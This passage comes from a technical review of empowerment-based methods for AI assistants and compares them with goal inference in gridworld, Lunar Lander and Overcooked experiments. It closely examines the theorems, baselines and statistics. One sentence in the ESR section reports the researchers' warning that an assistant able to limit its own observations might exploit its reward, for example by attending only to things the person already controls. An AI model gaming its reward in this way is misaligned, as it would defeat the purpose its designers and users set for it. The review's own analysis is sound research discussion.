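where the sum runs over all time steps t. Here, a_t is the person's action at step t, s_t is the state at that step, and s₊ is the state at a randomly chosen later time. The probability of each later time shrinks by a factor of g per step, so with g = 0.9 the measure looks about ten steps ahead on average. I is mutual information, as before.

This deals with the useless switches, because someone who wants one of the four things has no reason to use the switches in any particular way. If only the switches work, the person's actions therefore carry no information about the outcome. If the buttons work and the four goals are equally likely, the actions carry 2 bits of information about it.

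*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* connects the measure to what people gain. Its Theorem 3.1 can be rearranged as

average reward ≥ (e / β) × √(effective empowerment)

The reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is averaged over all the goals the person might have, and e is about 2.72. The person is noisily rational, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value of the action), so a higher β means they pick good actions more consistently. At β = 10, an action worth 0.1 more than another is 2.7 times as likely. With the same β and an effective empowerment of 1, the average reward is at least 0.27, and quadrupling effective empowerment doubles that minimum.

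The proof links effective empowerment to reward through the person's goal. Over a very long horizon, a single action has no lasting effect of its own. It still carries information about the distant future only because it indicates the person's goal, which shapes where they end up. Effective empowerment therefore cannot exceed the information that actions carry about the goal. A noisily rational person's actions reveal much about the goal only if some actions serve it much better than others. High effective empowerment thus requires that the person be able to earn a good reward.

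The theorem rests on strong assumptions. One is that every state is equally likely to be the person's goal. This does not hold in Lunar Lander, where pilots want to come to rest between the flags and do not want to crash. Another is that every state is reachable, which the proof uses to argue that the distant future does not depend on the present state. If the game ends when the craft lands, it cannot reach any other state, so the theorem does not cover the choice between landing and hovering.

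The person must also respond sensibly to how the assistant actually behaves. If a copilot swapped a pilot's keys, the pilot would have to know about the swap and press the opposite key. Because of this assumption, more control leads to more reward in the theorem but not in Ruiz-Serra's example. A beginner who is still learning how the copilot reacts may not satisfy it.

The bound also requires a long horizon. It is meant to hold when g is close enough to one, but the proof does not establish how close. It compares the two sides only in the limit, which does not strictly guarantee the inequality at any g below one. The experiments in the same work used g = 0.9.

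Even when every assumption holds, the theorem only sets a minimum for average reward, so it does not show that maximising effective empowerment maximises reward. Suppose β = e, which makes the minimum the square root of effective empowerment. If one copilot has an effective empowerment of 0.25 and an average reward of 0.9, and another has an effective empowerment of 0.36 and an average reward of 0.6, both satisfy the bound. Training on effective empowerment alone would produce the second, which earns less reward. Because the theorem concerns an average over goals, it also allows a copilot that helps with most landing sites but makes one of them impossible to reach.

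### Measuring the ability to achieve goals

If success is the aim, one could measure it more directly. In a June 2020 talk, Alex Turner (TurnTrout on the forum LessWrong) proposed thinking of power as a person's average ability to achieve many different goals.

Turner and colleagues had already formalized this idea. They take many possible reward functions, work out the best result an agent could achieve under each, and average the results. If each final state has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent with only one final state available gets 1/2 on average. With two available it gets 2/3, and with three it gets 3/4. Each further option adds less, whereas empowerment rises by one bit whenever the number of options doubles. Turner and colleagues consider their measure better suited than empowerment to this kind of decision problem.

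The route to more power, in this sense, is not always the best one. In one of their examples, one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The route to the second state is still the best choice for two-thirds of randomly drawn reward functions. In that case, an assistant that always steered people toward the state with the most power would put most of them on a worse route.

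The average also assumes that the agent always finds the best plan. Turner's example is a person facing a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot. There may be some strange series of twitches that would incapacitate anyone watching, and a perfect planner would start with it. By that standard the person has a lot of power, which is absurd. Turner therefore suggested counting only what a learner of roughly human ability would come up with, given the person's experience and a goal, and empowerment needs the same correction.

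At the talk, Ben Pace asked how anyone would determine which plans a human can find. Turner suggested limiting the learner's experience or search time, but admitted he had no clean answer. Another participant, habryka, pointed out that an average over goals depends on how much weight each goal gets. Turner proposed treating all states alike, which is workable in a small finite world but brings back the assumption that people are as likely to want one thing as another.

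Heitzig and Potham have since worked out a measure of this kind. For each possible goal, they calculate the probability C that the person would attain it if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. The calculation uses a model of how people actually behave and how the robot will respond. A person's power is then

log2 of the sum of C^ζ over all goals

where ζ is a number above 1 that gives extra weight to goals the person can attain reliably. They favour ζ = 2.

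One consequence is that a person can have too many options. Suppose that someone choosing from a menu is ten times as likely to pick the option they want as any other particular option. Leaving out the discount, the figures are:

| Options | Empowerment | Chance of getting the wanted one | Power with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 91% | 0.73 bits |
| 9 | 3.17 bits | 56% | 1.47 bits |
| 50 | 5.64 bits | 17% | 0.52 bits |

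Empowerment keeps rising as options are added, while power peaks at nine options. That peak depends on ζ, and there would be no peak at ζ = 1. But the falling chance of success comes from the person, and it matters to anyone whose goal was already among the options when there were fewer of them.

The measure also treats delay more sensibly. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that must carry out one of two orders from a person who gives the wrong one 10 percent of the time. Asking for confirmation once raises the discounted chance that the person gets what they want from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly. The robot eventually obeys, because the person could not attain either goal if it never did. A copilot that always hovered would fail by the same standard, since no pilot could land with it.

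The robot does, however, need a set of possible goals and a model of how people pursue each one, both of which AvE was designed to do without. It does not have to guess which goal the pilot has, so it will not mistake an unexpected key press, made to brake, for a sign that the pilot wants the other landing pad. But if the set leaves out the flat ground between the pads, the pilot's ability to land there adds nothing to the score. Heitzig and Potham have so far examined the measure only in small theoretical examples.

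## The first gridworld test against goal inference

Du and colleagues first tested AvE in a simulated shared workspace, under conditions close to the favourable case in the theory. A person walks across a grid to a randomly chosen goal while an assistant moves heavy blocks that stand in the way. An assistant that inferred the goal was faster than AvE when it had a short list of possible goals that included the right one. When the list was too long or left out the right goal, the goal-inferring assistant failed in up to half of the trials.

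### The set-up

The simulated person moves greedily, taking whichever step leads closer to the goal, and cannot move blocks. The assistant can push a block into any adjacent open cell. It sees where the person and the blocks are, but not where the goal is. A trial fails if the person has not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

Du and colleagues tried various starting positions and report two in detail. In one, the person starts in a corner, with blocks on the only two neighbouring cells. In the other, they start at the centre, with a block on each of the four sides. On an open grid, empowerment is lowest in a corner and highest at the centre, and a trapped person needs help most. Du and colleagues tested each assistant on 100 random goals. Their paper does not give the grid's size. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* later made the task harder by adding blocks, and it shows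 a five-by-five grid. The worked examples below use that size.

The AvE assistant estimates empowerment with the sampling and counting method described earlier, using 1,000 trajectories and counting the final positions of both the person and the blocks. It assumes that the person can step into any free neighbouring cell, and has no information about how they choose. For a horizon of two moves, 1,000 samples are plenty, since five options per move give only 25 sequences. Four moves give 625, and the estimate would have about a 20 percent chance of missing a cell that only one sequence reaches.

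Du and colleagues gave the comparison assistant, which uses goal inference, three kinds of goal list: two candidates including the true goal, two candidates without it, and every cell on the grid.

### Success rates and steps

| Start | Assistant | Trials that succeeded | Mean steps in those trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Goal inference, two candidates, true goal included | 100% | 2.57 |
| Centre | Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 55% | 3.3 |
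| Centre | Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Centre | Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Centre | Variance bonus | 100% | 6.71 |
| Corner | Goal inference, two candidates, true goal included | 100% | 4.35 |
| Corner | Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% | 4.51 |
| Corner | Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% | 4.35 |
| Corner | Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 |

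With an oracle, an assistant that knows the goal, the person needed 1.91 steps on average from the centre and 4.1 from the corner.

When goal inference had a short list of candidate goals that included the true one, both methods had the same success rate, but empowerment took 87 percent more steps from the centre and 20 percent more from the corner. The larger difference at the centre makes sense because the four blocks stand symmetrically around the person. Counting options therefore gives the assistant no reason to first open the side that leads to the goal, and a greedy person doesn't use an opening on the wrong side.

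A reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues asked how the variance bonus would do on the same task. At the centre, it succeeded every time but needed 40 percent more steps than empowerment. Across all the gridworld experiments, replacing empowerment with the variance bonus lowered the success rate by 1 percent. In the failed trials, the bonus, a less accurate measure, led the assistant to block the goal.

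### How a trial gets stuck

Blocked goals also account for the failures of goal inference. Suppose the person is at the centre of a five-by-five grid, and the goal is two cells directly above, against the top wall. One of the four blocks is between them. The assistant is unsure of the goal and pushes that block up one cell to let the person out, which puts the block on top of the goal.

The person steps up into the vacated cell and is now beside the goal. No available step leads any closer, so they wait. Because the assistant sees no further movement, its probabilities don't change and it leaves the block in place. Nothing changes until the trial ends at 1,000 steps. Du and colleagues describe this as an infinite loop in which the person "cannot act further to inform the agent".

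But waiting can be informative. In this example, a greedy person would stop in that cell only if the goal were under the block above, because for any other goal some step would bring them closer. Suppose the assistant allows for some noise, and expects the person to wait 90 percent of the time if the goal is under the block and 10 percent of the time if it is elsewhere. If the 24 other cells start out equally likely, the probability that the goal is under the block rises to 28 percent after one wait, 78 percent after two and 97 percent after three. An assistant that considers every cell and has a good model of the person should therefore work out what is wrong within a few steps.

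The problem is harder when the assistant's list of goals leaves out the true one. No amount of evidence can then lead the assistant to the true goal, as with the flat ground between the two landing pads.

The high failure rates with a complete list therefore suggest a weakness in this assistant rather than in goal inference itself. A block pushed to a random cell of a five-by-five grid would cover the goal only about 4 percent of the time, so bad luck is unlikely to explain a failure rate of 50 percent. How the assistant chose its moves probably mattered a good deal. One reviewer asked how it updated its probabilities, and another could not tell what part reinforcement learning played in the gridworld. Du and colleagues have since published the code, including the gridworld, so others can inspect and change the baseline.

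Goal inference can also work when there are many possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft, where there are on the order of 10^400 possible goals. The assistant can still learn from what the person builds, because houses have a regular structure. The gridworld has only twenty-four possible goal cells, and a greedy person's first free step rules out many of them. But a person with blocks on every side cannot take that step, so the assistant may have to make its first move without any evidence of the goal.

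### What the numbers can bear

Du and colleagues give no margins of error, but with 100 trials, a measured success rate of 50 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 40 to 60 percent. The differences between 50 and 55 percent at the centre and between 90 and 92 percent in the corner could therefore be chance. The differences between empowerment and both kinds of flawed list are larger, and even the smallest, 100 against 92 percent, is unlikely to be chance. If two assistants were equally reliable, all eight failures would fall on the same one less than 1 percent of the time. Even with 100 successes in 100 trials, though, the true success rate could be about 97 percent.

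The mean step counts need more careful reading because they leave out failed trials. At the centre, goal inference with every cell on its list has the lowest mean apart from the oracle, at 2.27 steps, but the person arrived in only half of the trials. If each failure counts as 1,000 steps, the mean is about 501.

The 1,000-step limit is arbitrary, so it is more useful to ask how costly a failure must be before empowerment comes out ahead. At the centre, with every cell a candidate, the two methods have equal averages when a failed trial counts as 7.3 steps:

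0.5 × 2.27 + 0.5 × 7.3 ≈ 4.8

With the true goal missing from the list, the break-even figure is 6.6 steps per failure. In the corner, where failures are rarer, it is between 13 and 14 for both kinds of list. Empowerment is a better choice than this baseline for anyone who considers a failure worse than that. A better baseline would have to finish the trials that now fail in fewer steps than these, on average, to beat empowerment on speed.

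None of this covers uncertainty about the task itself. A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper observed that, in both test domains, being able to reach more states directly improves the chance of reaching the goal. The reviewer asked about harder environments with hazards or obstacles. The acceptance decision also lists the paper's "simplistic domains" as a limitation. The grid contains nothing like the dead-end tunnel described earlier, where a person loses options by reaching the goal.

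### Could a better baseline close the gap?

When the list includes every cell, an assistant that treated waiting as evidence could probably close the gap. In the example, the person takes one step, waits three times while the assistant becomes confident, waits once more while it pushes the block aside, and then steps onto the goal. That takes six steps, fewer than the 7.3 that would match empowerment. This is only an estimate, because other layouts may take longer and Du and colleagues did not test such an assistant.

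When the true goal is missing from the assistant's list, the assistant must first notice that it is missing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for this. The robot estimates both what the person wants and how well any of the objectives it knows can explain the person's behaviour. The second estimate is the β of the previous section, which measures how consistently someone picks good actions. If the person's actions look poor under every known objective, the estimate of β falls, and the robot can conclude that it does not understand the person.

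On the grid, the person has five options at each step, so someone whose goal the assistant knows nothing about might wait 20 percent of the time. Suppose someone who wanted either of the two candidate goals would wait only 2 percent of the time. After three waits, an assistant that started out 95 percent sure that the person's goal was on its list would be 98 percent sure that it wasn't.

Bobu and colleagues point out that a robot may mistake a missing objective for slight noise in the person's behaviour, especially if it has many objectives to choose from. It then needs much more input to tell the two apart, and they call for research on how to obtain varied input. A person who waits for hundreds of steps supplies plenty of input, but all of it is the same. Even an assistant that knows its list of objectives is wrong still has to decide which block to move.

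A cruder repair, which needs no inference, would be to have the assistant push away the nearest block if the person has stood still for three steps. This would free the goal in the example whether or not it was on the list. A designer could add the rule in a few minutes, but would first have to anticipate this failure. The empowerment assistant succeeded in every reported trial without a special rule for blocked goals, which is a point in its favour.

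### A person who only waits

The simulated person makes the deadlock worse than it would usually be with a real one. Someone whose path is blocked would probably point at the block, push against it, walk around it or complain. The greedy program simulating the person does none of these things. It never steps away from the goal to signal a problem, and it cannot speak.

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, studied goal inference when the person can also give spoken or written instructions. They tested it partly in a gridworld with four coloured gems, often behind locked doors, where the assistant can fetch keys and open doors. The person can say "Can you pass me the red key?", even when there are several red keys. The assistant estimates the goal from the person's words and movements,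 then picks the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over all the goals that are still possible. It identified goals more accurately, and helped more, than a version that used only the person's actions. If the person beside the blocked goal could say "move that", the deadlock would end at once, even if the assistant had the wrong list of possible goals.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe a mistake that could prolong a deadlock. If an assistant treats its own actions as evidence about the person's goal, it might conclude from its inaction so far that the person wants something that requires no help. Their assistant avoids this by updating its estimate of the goal from the person's actions, not its own.

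### Switching between the two methods

Du and colleagues suggest combining goal inference with empowerment. Goal inference is faster when it works, and they argue that its failures "could easily be resolved by switching to the empowerment method". For example, if the person is standing next to a block that covers the goal, an assistant that raises their empowerment would move the block away. They leave the details, including the rule for when to switch, to later work.

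The horizon determines whether the switch would work as described. In the earlier example, the person stands one cell below the top wall, with the block on the goal between them and the wall. The table leaves out the other blocks and counts only the cells the person can reach on a five-by-five grid.

| Horizon | Block on the goal | Block one cell along the wall | Block two cells along the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
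| One move | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Two moves | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| Three moves | 18 | 18 | 18 |

With a horizon of one move, pushing the block off the goal raises the count. With two moves, the first push makes one cell reachable but another unreachable, so the count stays the same and an assistant must plan two pushes ahead to find any benefit. With three moves, moving the block to either position along the wall is no better than leaving it on the goal. A longer horizon solved the problem in the tunnel example, but here it removes the incentive to help. A hybrid would need a short horizon for this task, or a rule that prefers moving a block to leaving it when the counts are equal.

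Puig, Shu and colleagues (*NOPA*, 2023) built a different kind of hybrid for household tasks such as setting a table. They cite AvE as a success in certain domains, but expect help without knowledge of the goal to be counterproductive in many real-world settings. Their assistant therefore moves from general to specific help as its estimate of the goal becomes more certain. If it can infer that the person needs plates but not which table they are for, it hands the person the plates instead of guessing the table.

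A neural network proposes possible goals, and a planner predicts what the person would do next under each. The assistant drops a goal when the person does something its prediction does not include, and gets new ones from the network when none are left. On the grid, a person who unexpectedly stopped would trigger this process. The network might still never propose the right cell, but the assistant would not keep the same two wrong candidates for 1,000 steps.

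Puig and colleagues also give the assistant a reason to undo its mistakes. It scores each possible contribution by how likely the person is to need it and how much time it would save, then subtracts the effort required and a penalty for leaving objects away from their original places. The assistant therefore tends to put back objects that the person turns out not to need. In simulated apartments, with either a planning program or a human player as the person, this assistant did significantly better than all the alternatives they tested. But the penalty would need changing for Du and colleagues' grid, because the blocks' original places trapped the person.

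## Lunar Lander with simulated pilots

Before testing their lander copilot with people, Du and colleagues tried it with four simulated pilots that each fly badly in a different way. The variance bonus raised the landing rate by 22 percentage points for one pilot and by 4 and 8 points for two others, but made no real difference for the fourth.

### The game

The player must land a falling craft between two flags, using a main engine and two side thrusters. A round lasts at most 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds at normal speed, and ends sooner if the craft crashes, leaves the screen or comes to rest. The player loses points for crashing, flying off the screen or running out of time.

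The standard version of *Lunar Lander*, from the Farama Foundation, has four commands. Its landing pad never moves, so a copilot could learn to land there without a pilot. The version with six commands and a random landing site, which makes the pilot necessary, comes from the 2018 study by Reddy and colleagues.

Du and colleagues write on their project page that people find the game hard because human reactions are slow, the controls are sensitive and the craft moves fast. The engine also pushes along the craft's own axis, so a player who brakes while the craft is tilted gains sideways speed and then has to tilt the other way to lose it. Reddy and colleagues report in a 2018 article about their study that people rarely win on their own because they can't keep the craft stable.

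Reddy, Dragan and Levine made the craft's legs more resistant to impact for their study with people, so their released code has one version of the game for bots and another for humans. Landing rates in their simulations are therefore not directly comparable with those of their human players.

### Four ways to fly badly

Du and colleagues took their simulated pilots from the 2018 study. They first trained a program to play the game by deep Q-learning, with the position of the flags among its inputs. Both papers call this the optimal pilot, but it landed only 58.2 percent of the time in the 2020 experiment and 72 percent in 2018. The four flawed pilots are:

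- Noop, which presses nothing.
- Laggy, which at each step repeats its previous command with probability 0.85 and otherwise does what the trained pilot would do.
- Noisy, which follows the trained pilot but gives a wrong command with probability 0.3.
- Sensor, which fires the side thrusters to move toward the flags and never uses the main engine.

Reddy and colleagues meant the Laggy pilot to represent a person with slow reactions, and the Noisy pilot to represent a person who sometimes hits the wrong key. The Sensor pilot only shows the copilot where to go and leaves the flying to it. They suggest that some people may be willing to do no more than that.

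### Training, testing and results

For each flawed pilot, Du and colleagues trained one copilot with the bonus and one without, over 500 games. These could take a person almost three hours at normal speed, so simulated pilots are a practical way to try out settings. They then paired each copilot with every pilot, including those it had not trained with. They counted landings in 100 games and averaged the results over ten random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices.

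The bonus had a weight of 0.001, the best value in their search. The table shows how often each pilot landed alone and with the best copilot of each kind.

| Pilot | Alone | Copilot without the bonus | Copilot with the bonus | Change due to the bonus (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noop | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% | +3.8 |
| Laggy | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% | −1.1 |
| Noisy | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% | +22.2 |
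| Sensor | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% | +8.0 |

The bonus raised the four pilots' average landing rate from 13.9 to 22.1 percent, with two-thirds of that gain coming from the Noisy pilot. According to the project page, the bonus led to more landings across the simulated trials, but the paper notes that the Laggy pilot was an exception.

Most of the landing rates are low. Every assisted pilot landed less often than the trained pilot did alone, and even the better copilot failed about nine times in ten with the Noop and Sensor pilots.

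### What the copilot did for each pilot

Having a copilot helped the Laggy pilot a great deal, but adding the bonus didn't help further, probably because the landing reward already teaches a copilot the steadying this pilot needs. In 2018, a copilot trained without a pilot helped the Laggy pilot about as much as one trained with that pilot.

The Noisy pilot did slightly worse with the copilot without the bonus than when flying alone. With the bonus, the copilot raised the pilot's result by 19 points over flying alone. Part of the large difference between the two copilots therefore comes from the poor performance of the one without the bonus.

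The Noop pilot never presses anything, so its effective empowerment is zero with any copilot, and its commands carry no information about where the flags are. Its gain therefore can't come from greater control. The copilot with the bonus must have flown better by itself or come down where it was more likely to find the flags by luck. Some of the improvement with the other pilots could also come from better flying by the copilot, and a landing rate can't separate that from greater control for the pilot.

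The Sensor pilot's result is disappointing for a different reason. This pilot constantly signals the direction of the flags, yet the landing rate of the copilot with the bonus was only 1.1 percentage points higher with it than with the Noop pilot. The two pilots aren't perfectly comparable, since the Sensor pilot's thruster commands also disturb the craft. But if the copilot had learned to use those commands as directions, the difference would probably be much larger.

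In 2018, Reddy and colleagues paired different copilots and pilots and got better results with the Sensor pilot. None of their copilots had an empowerment bonus. The following comparison uses their best copilot for each pilot.

| Pilot | 2018, no bonus | 2020, no bonus | 2020, with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noop | 18% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Laggy | 38% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Noisy | 23% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
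| Sensor | 46% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

For two pilots, the 2018 copilots did better than the copilot with the bonus. They did about as well for the Laggy pilot and somewhat worse for the Noisy one. The comparison is rough because each 2018 figure comes from only 100 games, so the true rate behind the 23 percent could easily be 15 or 31 percent. The set-ups also differed. In one 2018 experiment, the researchers adjusted the landing reward to suit the Sensor pilot. Still, the figures suggest that the 2020 baseline was weaker than it needed to be, and a stronger one might have left less for the bonus to improve. Nobody seems to have tested whether the bonus would improve the better 2018 copilots.

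### Choosing the best copilot and the best weight

There were four copilots of each kind, one for each training pilot, and Du and colleagues report the highest landing rate among the four. The highest of several uncertain measurements tends to be an overestimate. If four copilots were equally good and each measured rate had a standard error of 3 points, the highest would be about 3 points above the true rate on average. This bias affects both kinds of copilot, so it mostly cancels when they are compared with each other, but not when either is compared with the pilot alone. A real user also couldn't try four copilots for 100 games each.

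The search for a weight favoured only the copilots with the bonus. If it tried one weight for each factor of ten from 0.00001 to 10, it tried seven. In the worst case, with the best weight chosen separately for each pilot, the reported rate would be the best of 28 measurements for the copilots with the bonus and the best of four for the others. With a standard error of 3 points, that would create a difference of about 3 points between equally good copilots. The actual advantage was probably smaller, because the copilots used the same weight for every pilot. Even 3 points would be too little to explain the Noisy pilot's result, but it could account for much of the 3.8 points for the Noop pilot.

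A fairer test would also have tuned the copilots that lacked the bonus, most obviously by adjusting α, the copilot's tolerance for poor commands. Reddy and colleagues found that the best α for the Sensor pilot was 0, which gives the copilot full control, while the best for the Laggy and Noisy pilots was about 0.5. If the 2020 experiment used one value throughout, it must have suited some pilots better than others. The bonus changes the gaps between the values of different commands, and so changes which commands the copilot rejects. Changing α alone might therefore provide some of the same benefit.

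The paper doesn't state α, the length of the random simulated flights, or how many weights the search covered. The program can't run without the first two, so they should be in the code that Du and colleagues released, which has a separate directory for the lander.

One of the paper's reviewers thought the weight seemed critical and asked Du and colleagues to explain its effect more thoroughly. Du's doctoral thesis, *Human-Centric Reward Design* (2023), includes the same experiment but gives no landing rates for other weights. In the earlier toy model, a small increase in the weight could switch the copilot from landing to hovering, so it would be useful to know whether 0.0005 and 0.002 work about as well as 0.001.

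The same reviewer worried that both of the paper's tests involved few possible actions. Replying to the NeurIPS reviewers, Du's team accept that the computation needed for the bonus grows exponentially with the number of possible actions. They point out that some useful applications, such as steering a wheelchair or steadying a spoon, need only a few. For machines with many, they suggest sampling only the actions most relevant to the task.

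### No error bars

Neither the paper nor the thesis gives margins of error for the landing rates. Each rate is based on 1,000 games, 100 for each of ten seeds. With that many games, chance differences between individual games are too small to explain the gains for the Noop, Noisy and Sensor pilots, but they could easily explain the 1.1-point loss for the Laggy pilot.

But repeating the same reinforcement learning with a new seed can produce quite different copilots, and playing more games with each copilot doesn't remove that source of error. If the ten seeds are ten separate training runs, the standard error of a difference between two averages is about 0.45 times the standard deviation between runs. A difference needs to be roughly twice its standard error to be convincing, so the Noop pilot's gain would be in doubt if the standard deviation were above about 4 points, and the Sensor pilot's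 if it were above about 9. The Noisy pilot's gain would be in doubt only above 25 points, and a standard deviation that large is unlikely when one of the two averages is just 8.5 percent.

In the 2018 study, the Laggy pilot's average reward with a copilot was 8, with a standard error of 30 across ten seeds. For the Noisy and Sensor pilots, also with a copilot, the standard error rounded to zero. Variation may be large for one pilot and tiny for another, so the smaller gains in the 2020 experiment can't be judged without knowing how much its results varied.

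The results also omit crash rates. In 2018, a copilot without the bonus cut the Noisy pilot's crashes from 70 to 16 percent of games and raised its landings from 15 to 24 percent. The other 60 percent of games with the copilot ended some other way, for example by running out of time. Because the bonus can encourage hovering, it could turn crashes into time-outs without changing the landing rate. For a real drone, that might be a great improvement, or the drone might run out of battery in mid-air.

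### From simulated flaws to human ones

The simulated pilots make errors that are easier to correct than many human errors. The Noisy pilot gives about 15 wrong commands a second, but each error is independent of the others and usually lasts one fiftieth of a second. A person who presses the wrong key might hold it for a quarter of a second, or 12 steps in a row. The chance that the Noisy pilot gets any given 12 consecutive steps wrong is about one in two million. A copilot that sees the last 20 inputs can often tell what the Noisy pilot is trying to do from the majority of them, but a held key would fill most of those inputs with the same mistake.

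The Laggy pilot is also an odd model of slow reactions. Each of its choices lasts only 6.7 steps on average, or 0.13 seconds. More importantly, each new command it chooses is the right one for the craft's current state. People respond to what the craft was doing a moment ago, so even their new commands may be out of date. They also make the same mistakes repeatedly, such as braking too late, whereas the flaws of the Laggy and Noisy pilots are random.

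Each simulated pilot follows the same rule however often the copilot overrides it, but people may give worse commands when a copilot ignores them. Reddy and colleagues also expect users to adapt to a copilot's behavior. A search for the best weight using simulated pilots will therefore miss some of the harm of overriding, and may lead to a weight that is too high for people. The simulations could also underestimate the copilot's benefit, because people can learn to work with a copilot that steadies the craft.

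Du and colleagues kept the weight of 0.001 for their study with people. They also trained each copilot with the Laggy pilot, the only pilot that had not benefited from the bonus.

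## Later simulations with more obstacles, a kitchen task and bystanders

Du and colleagues report detailed gridworld results only for two or four blocks and one person. Later researchers added more blocks, tried a cooking game, and put a second person on the grid. With five or more blocks, and in two of the three kitchens, an AvE assistant did worse than one that acted at random. A newer method, ESR, beat AvE in all of these harder tests. With two people on the grid, assistants trained to empower one often reduced the other's control.

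### Learning empowerment from experience

Where the variance bonus relies on simulated random commands, ESR, the method introduced in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, learns from recorded play how much the person's actual choices change what happens later. It repeats four steps:

1. The person and the assistant act together, and the software records every state and both parties' actions.
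2. Three neural networks learn from the recordings which later states tend to follow which moments.
3. The difference between two of the networks' scores gives the assistant a reward.
4. The assistant learns by reinforcement to collect more of this reward, and the cycle starts again.

Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, called a representation. The three representations are:

- φ(s, a_R, a_H), for the current state s, the assistant's action a_R and the person's action a_H;
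- φ′(s, a_R), for the same state and assistant's action, but without the person's action;
- ψ(s₊), for a state some steps later.

The software scores how well a moment fits a later state by multiplying the numbers in the same positions of their two lists and adding up the products. It does this once with φ and ψ, and once with φ′ and ψ.

The scores are meaningless until the networks are trained with a contrastive loss, which rewards them for telling true pairs from false ones. For example, the software might take three moments from the recordings, each paired with a state that really followed it, and score the first moment against all three later states. If the true state scores 2 and the other two score 0, the loss gives the true state a probability of e² / (e² + 1 + 1), or 79 percent. Training adjusts the networks to raise that probability, and does the same for matching each later state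 to the right moment. Because the future is partly random, the networks cannot always pick correctly, and at best they learn the actual probabilities.

After enough training, φ's score is the logarithm of a ratio, plus a constant. The ratio is the probability of the later state after this moment, divided by its probability in general. The score for φ′ is the same except that it leaves out the person's action. Subtracting one from the other cancels the general probability:

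reward = log [ P(s₊ | s, a_R, a_H) / P(s₊ | s, a_R) ] + constant

Suppose a person at a junction presses "up" half the time and "down" half the time, and ends up in the matching room 90 percent of the time. Before the press, the probability of ending up in the upper room is 50 percent. If the person presses "up" and reaches the upper room, the reward, leaving out the constant, is log2 (0.9 / 0.5), or 0.85 bits. If they press "up" and end up in the lower room, it is log2 (0.1 / 0.5), or −2.32 bits. The average reward is 0.53 bits, which is the mutual information between the press and the room. If the assistant blocks the way to the upper room, the press no longer affects which room the person ends up in, and the reward is zero.

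The researchers point out that the constant does not affect which behaviour is best. This is true if the game never ends or always lasts the same number of steps. But in a game that ends on landing, a positive constant would reward the copilot for every extra step in the air, much like the hovering bonus in the earlier toy model. Anyone adapting ESR to Lunar Lander would have to remove the constant or correct for it.

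A version of the assistant that pursued only the immediate reward did far worse than one that also counted later rewards. Leaving the assistant's own action out of the networks' inputs hurt performance most on the grids with many blocks. The researchers think this is because the networks then have to infer the assistant's action, which makes the estimate noisier.

ESR does not need a simulator, but it needs a lot of play. Its training curves extend to about 250,000 steps with two blocks and 1.5 million with ten. At one move per second, 1.5 million moves would take a person more than 17 days without a break. The assistant also has to observe the person's actions, which is easy with a joystick and harder in a real kitchen. The researchers add that an assistant able to limit its own observations might exploit the reward. For example, it could look only at things the person already controls.

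### More blocks on the grid

The ESR team repeated the gridworld tests with two, five, seven and ten blocks, averaging the results over 20 training runs. They tested ESR, AvE, Du and colleagues' goal inference, an assistant that acted at random, and "reward inference", which uses the person's behaviour to estimate the reward they seem to be pursuing.

With two blocks, AvE and ESR reached about the same reward. AvE learned faster, as expected, since it can calculate its bonus from the start while ESR must first train three networks. On the harder grids, ESR earned significantly more than AvE, which did worse than the random assistant. The goal-inference and reward-inference assistants also failed on all but the easiest grid.

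The drop between two and five blocks is surprising given Du and colleagues' results. When they put four blocks around a person at the centre, assistants using empowerment and assistants using the variance bonus both succeeded in all 100 trials. One more block should not reduce success from 100% to below chance, so other differences between the two experiments probably matter too. For example, Du and colleagues' main gridworld version of AvE counted distinct outcomes, whereas the ESR paper describes AvE as using the variance of random simulated endings.

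A noisy estimate alone would make an assistant behave more like the random one. An assistant does worse than random only if it consistently prefers bad arrangements. A random assistant will eventually move any block off any goal, but one that prefers a particular arrangement can settle on it even if a block covers the goal, and the person then waits until the trial ends.

The variance formula could create such a preference, because it puts all the recorded numbers into one list. If the retest included the blocks' positions, as the counting version of AvE does, the person's coordinates made up two of the six numbers from each simulated ending with two blocks, but only two of 22 with ten. The assistant could then raise its bonus by pushing blocks towards opposite walls, whether or not that helped the person. This would clear the middle of the grid but cover goals along the edges, where 16 of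 the 25 cells are. Counting distinct outcomes avoids the problem, since a block that never moves adds nothing to the count wherever it stands. Running the counting version on the larger grids would show how much of the failure is due to the variance bonus.

### A cook and an assistant

*Overcooked* is a cooperative video game in which two cooks fetch ingredients and prepare dishes in a shared kitchen. The ESR team used three layouts, including Cramped Room, where ingredients and dishes have to pass through a narrow space, and Coordination Ring, where they have to go around a ring. The simulated cook was a program trained to imitate recorded human play (behavioural cloning). The assistant could carry ingredients and dishes.

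| Kitchen | Random | AvE | Reward inference | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 69.26 | 5.13 ± 1.31 | 39.24 ± 0.35 | 91.33 ± 4.08 |
| Coordination Ring | 6.02 | 5.69 ± 0.93 | 5.96 ± 0.20 | 8.40 ± 0.69 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 59.36 | 36.71 ± 1.71 | 60.33 ± 0.26 | 72.00 ± 5.37 |

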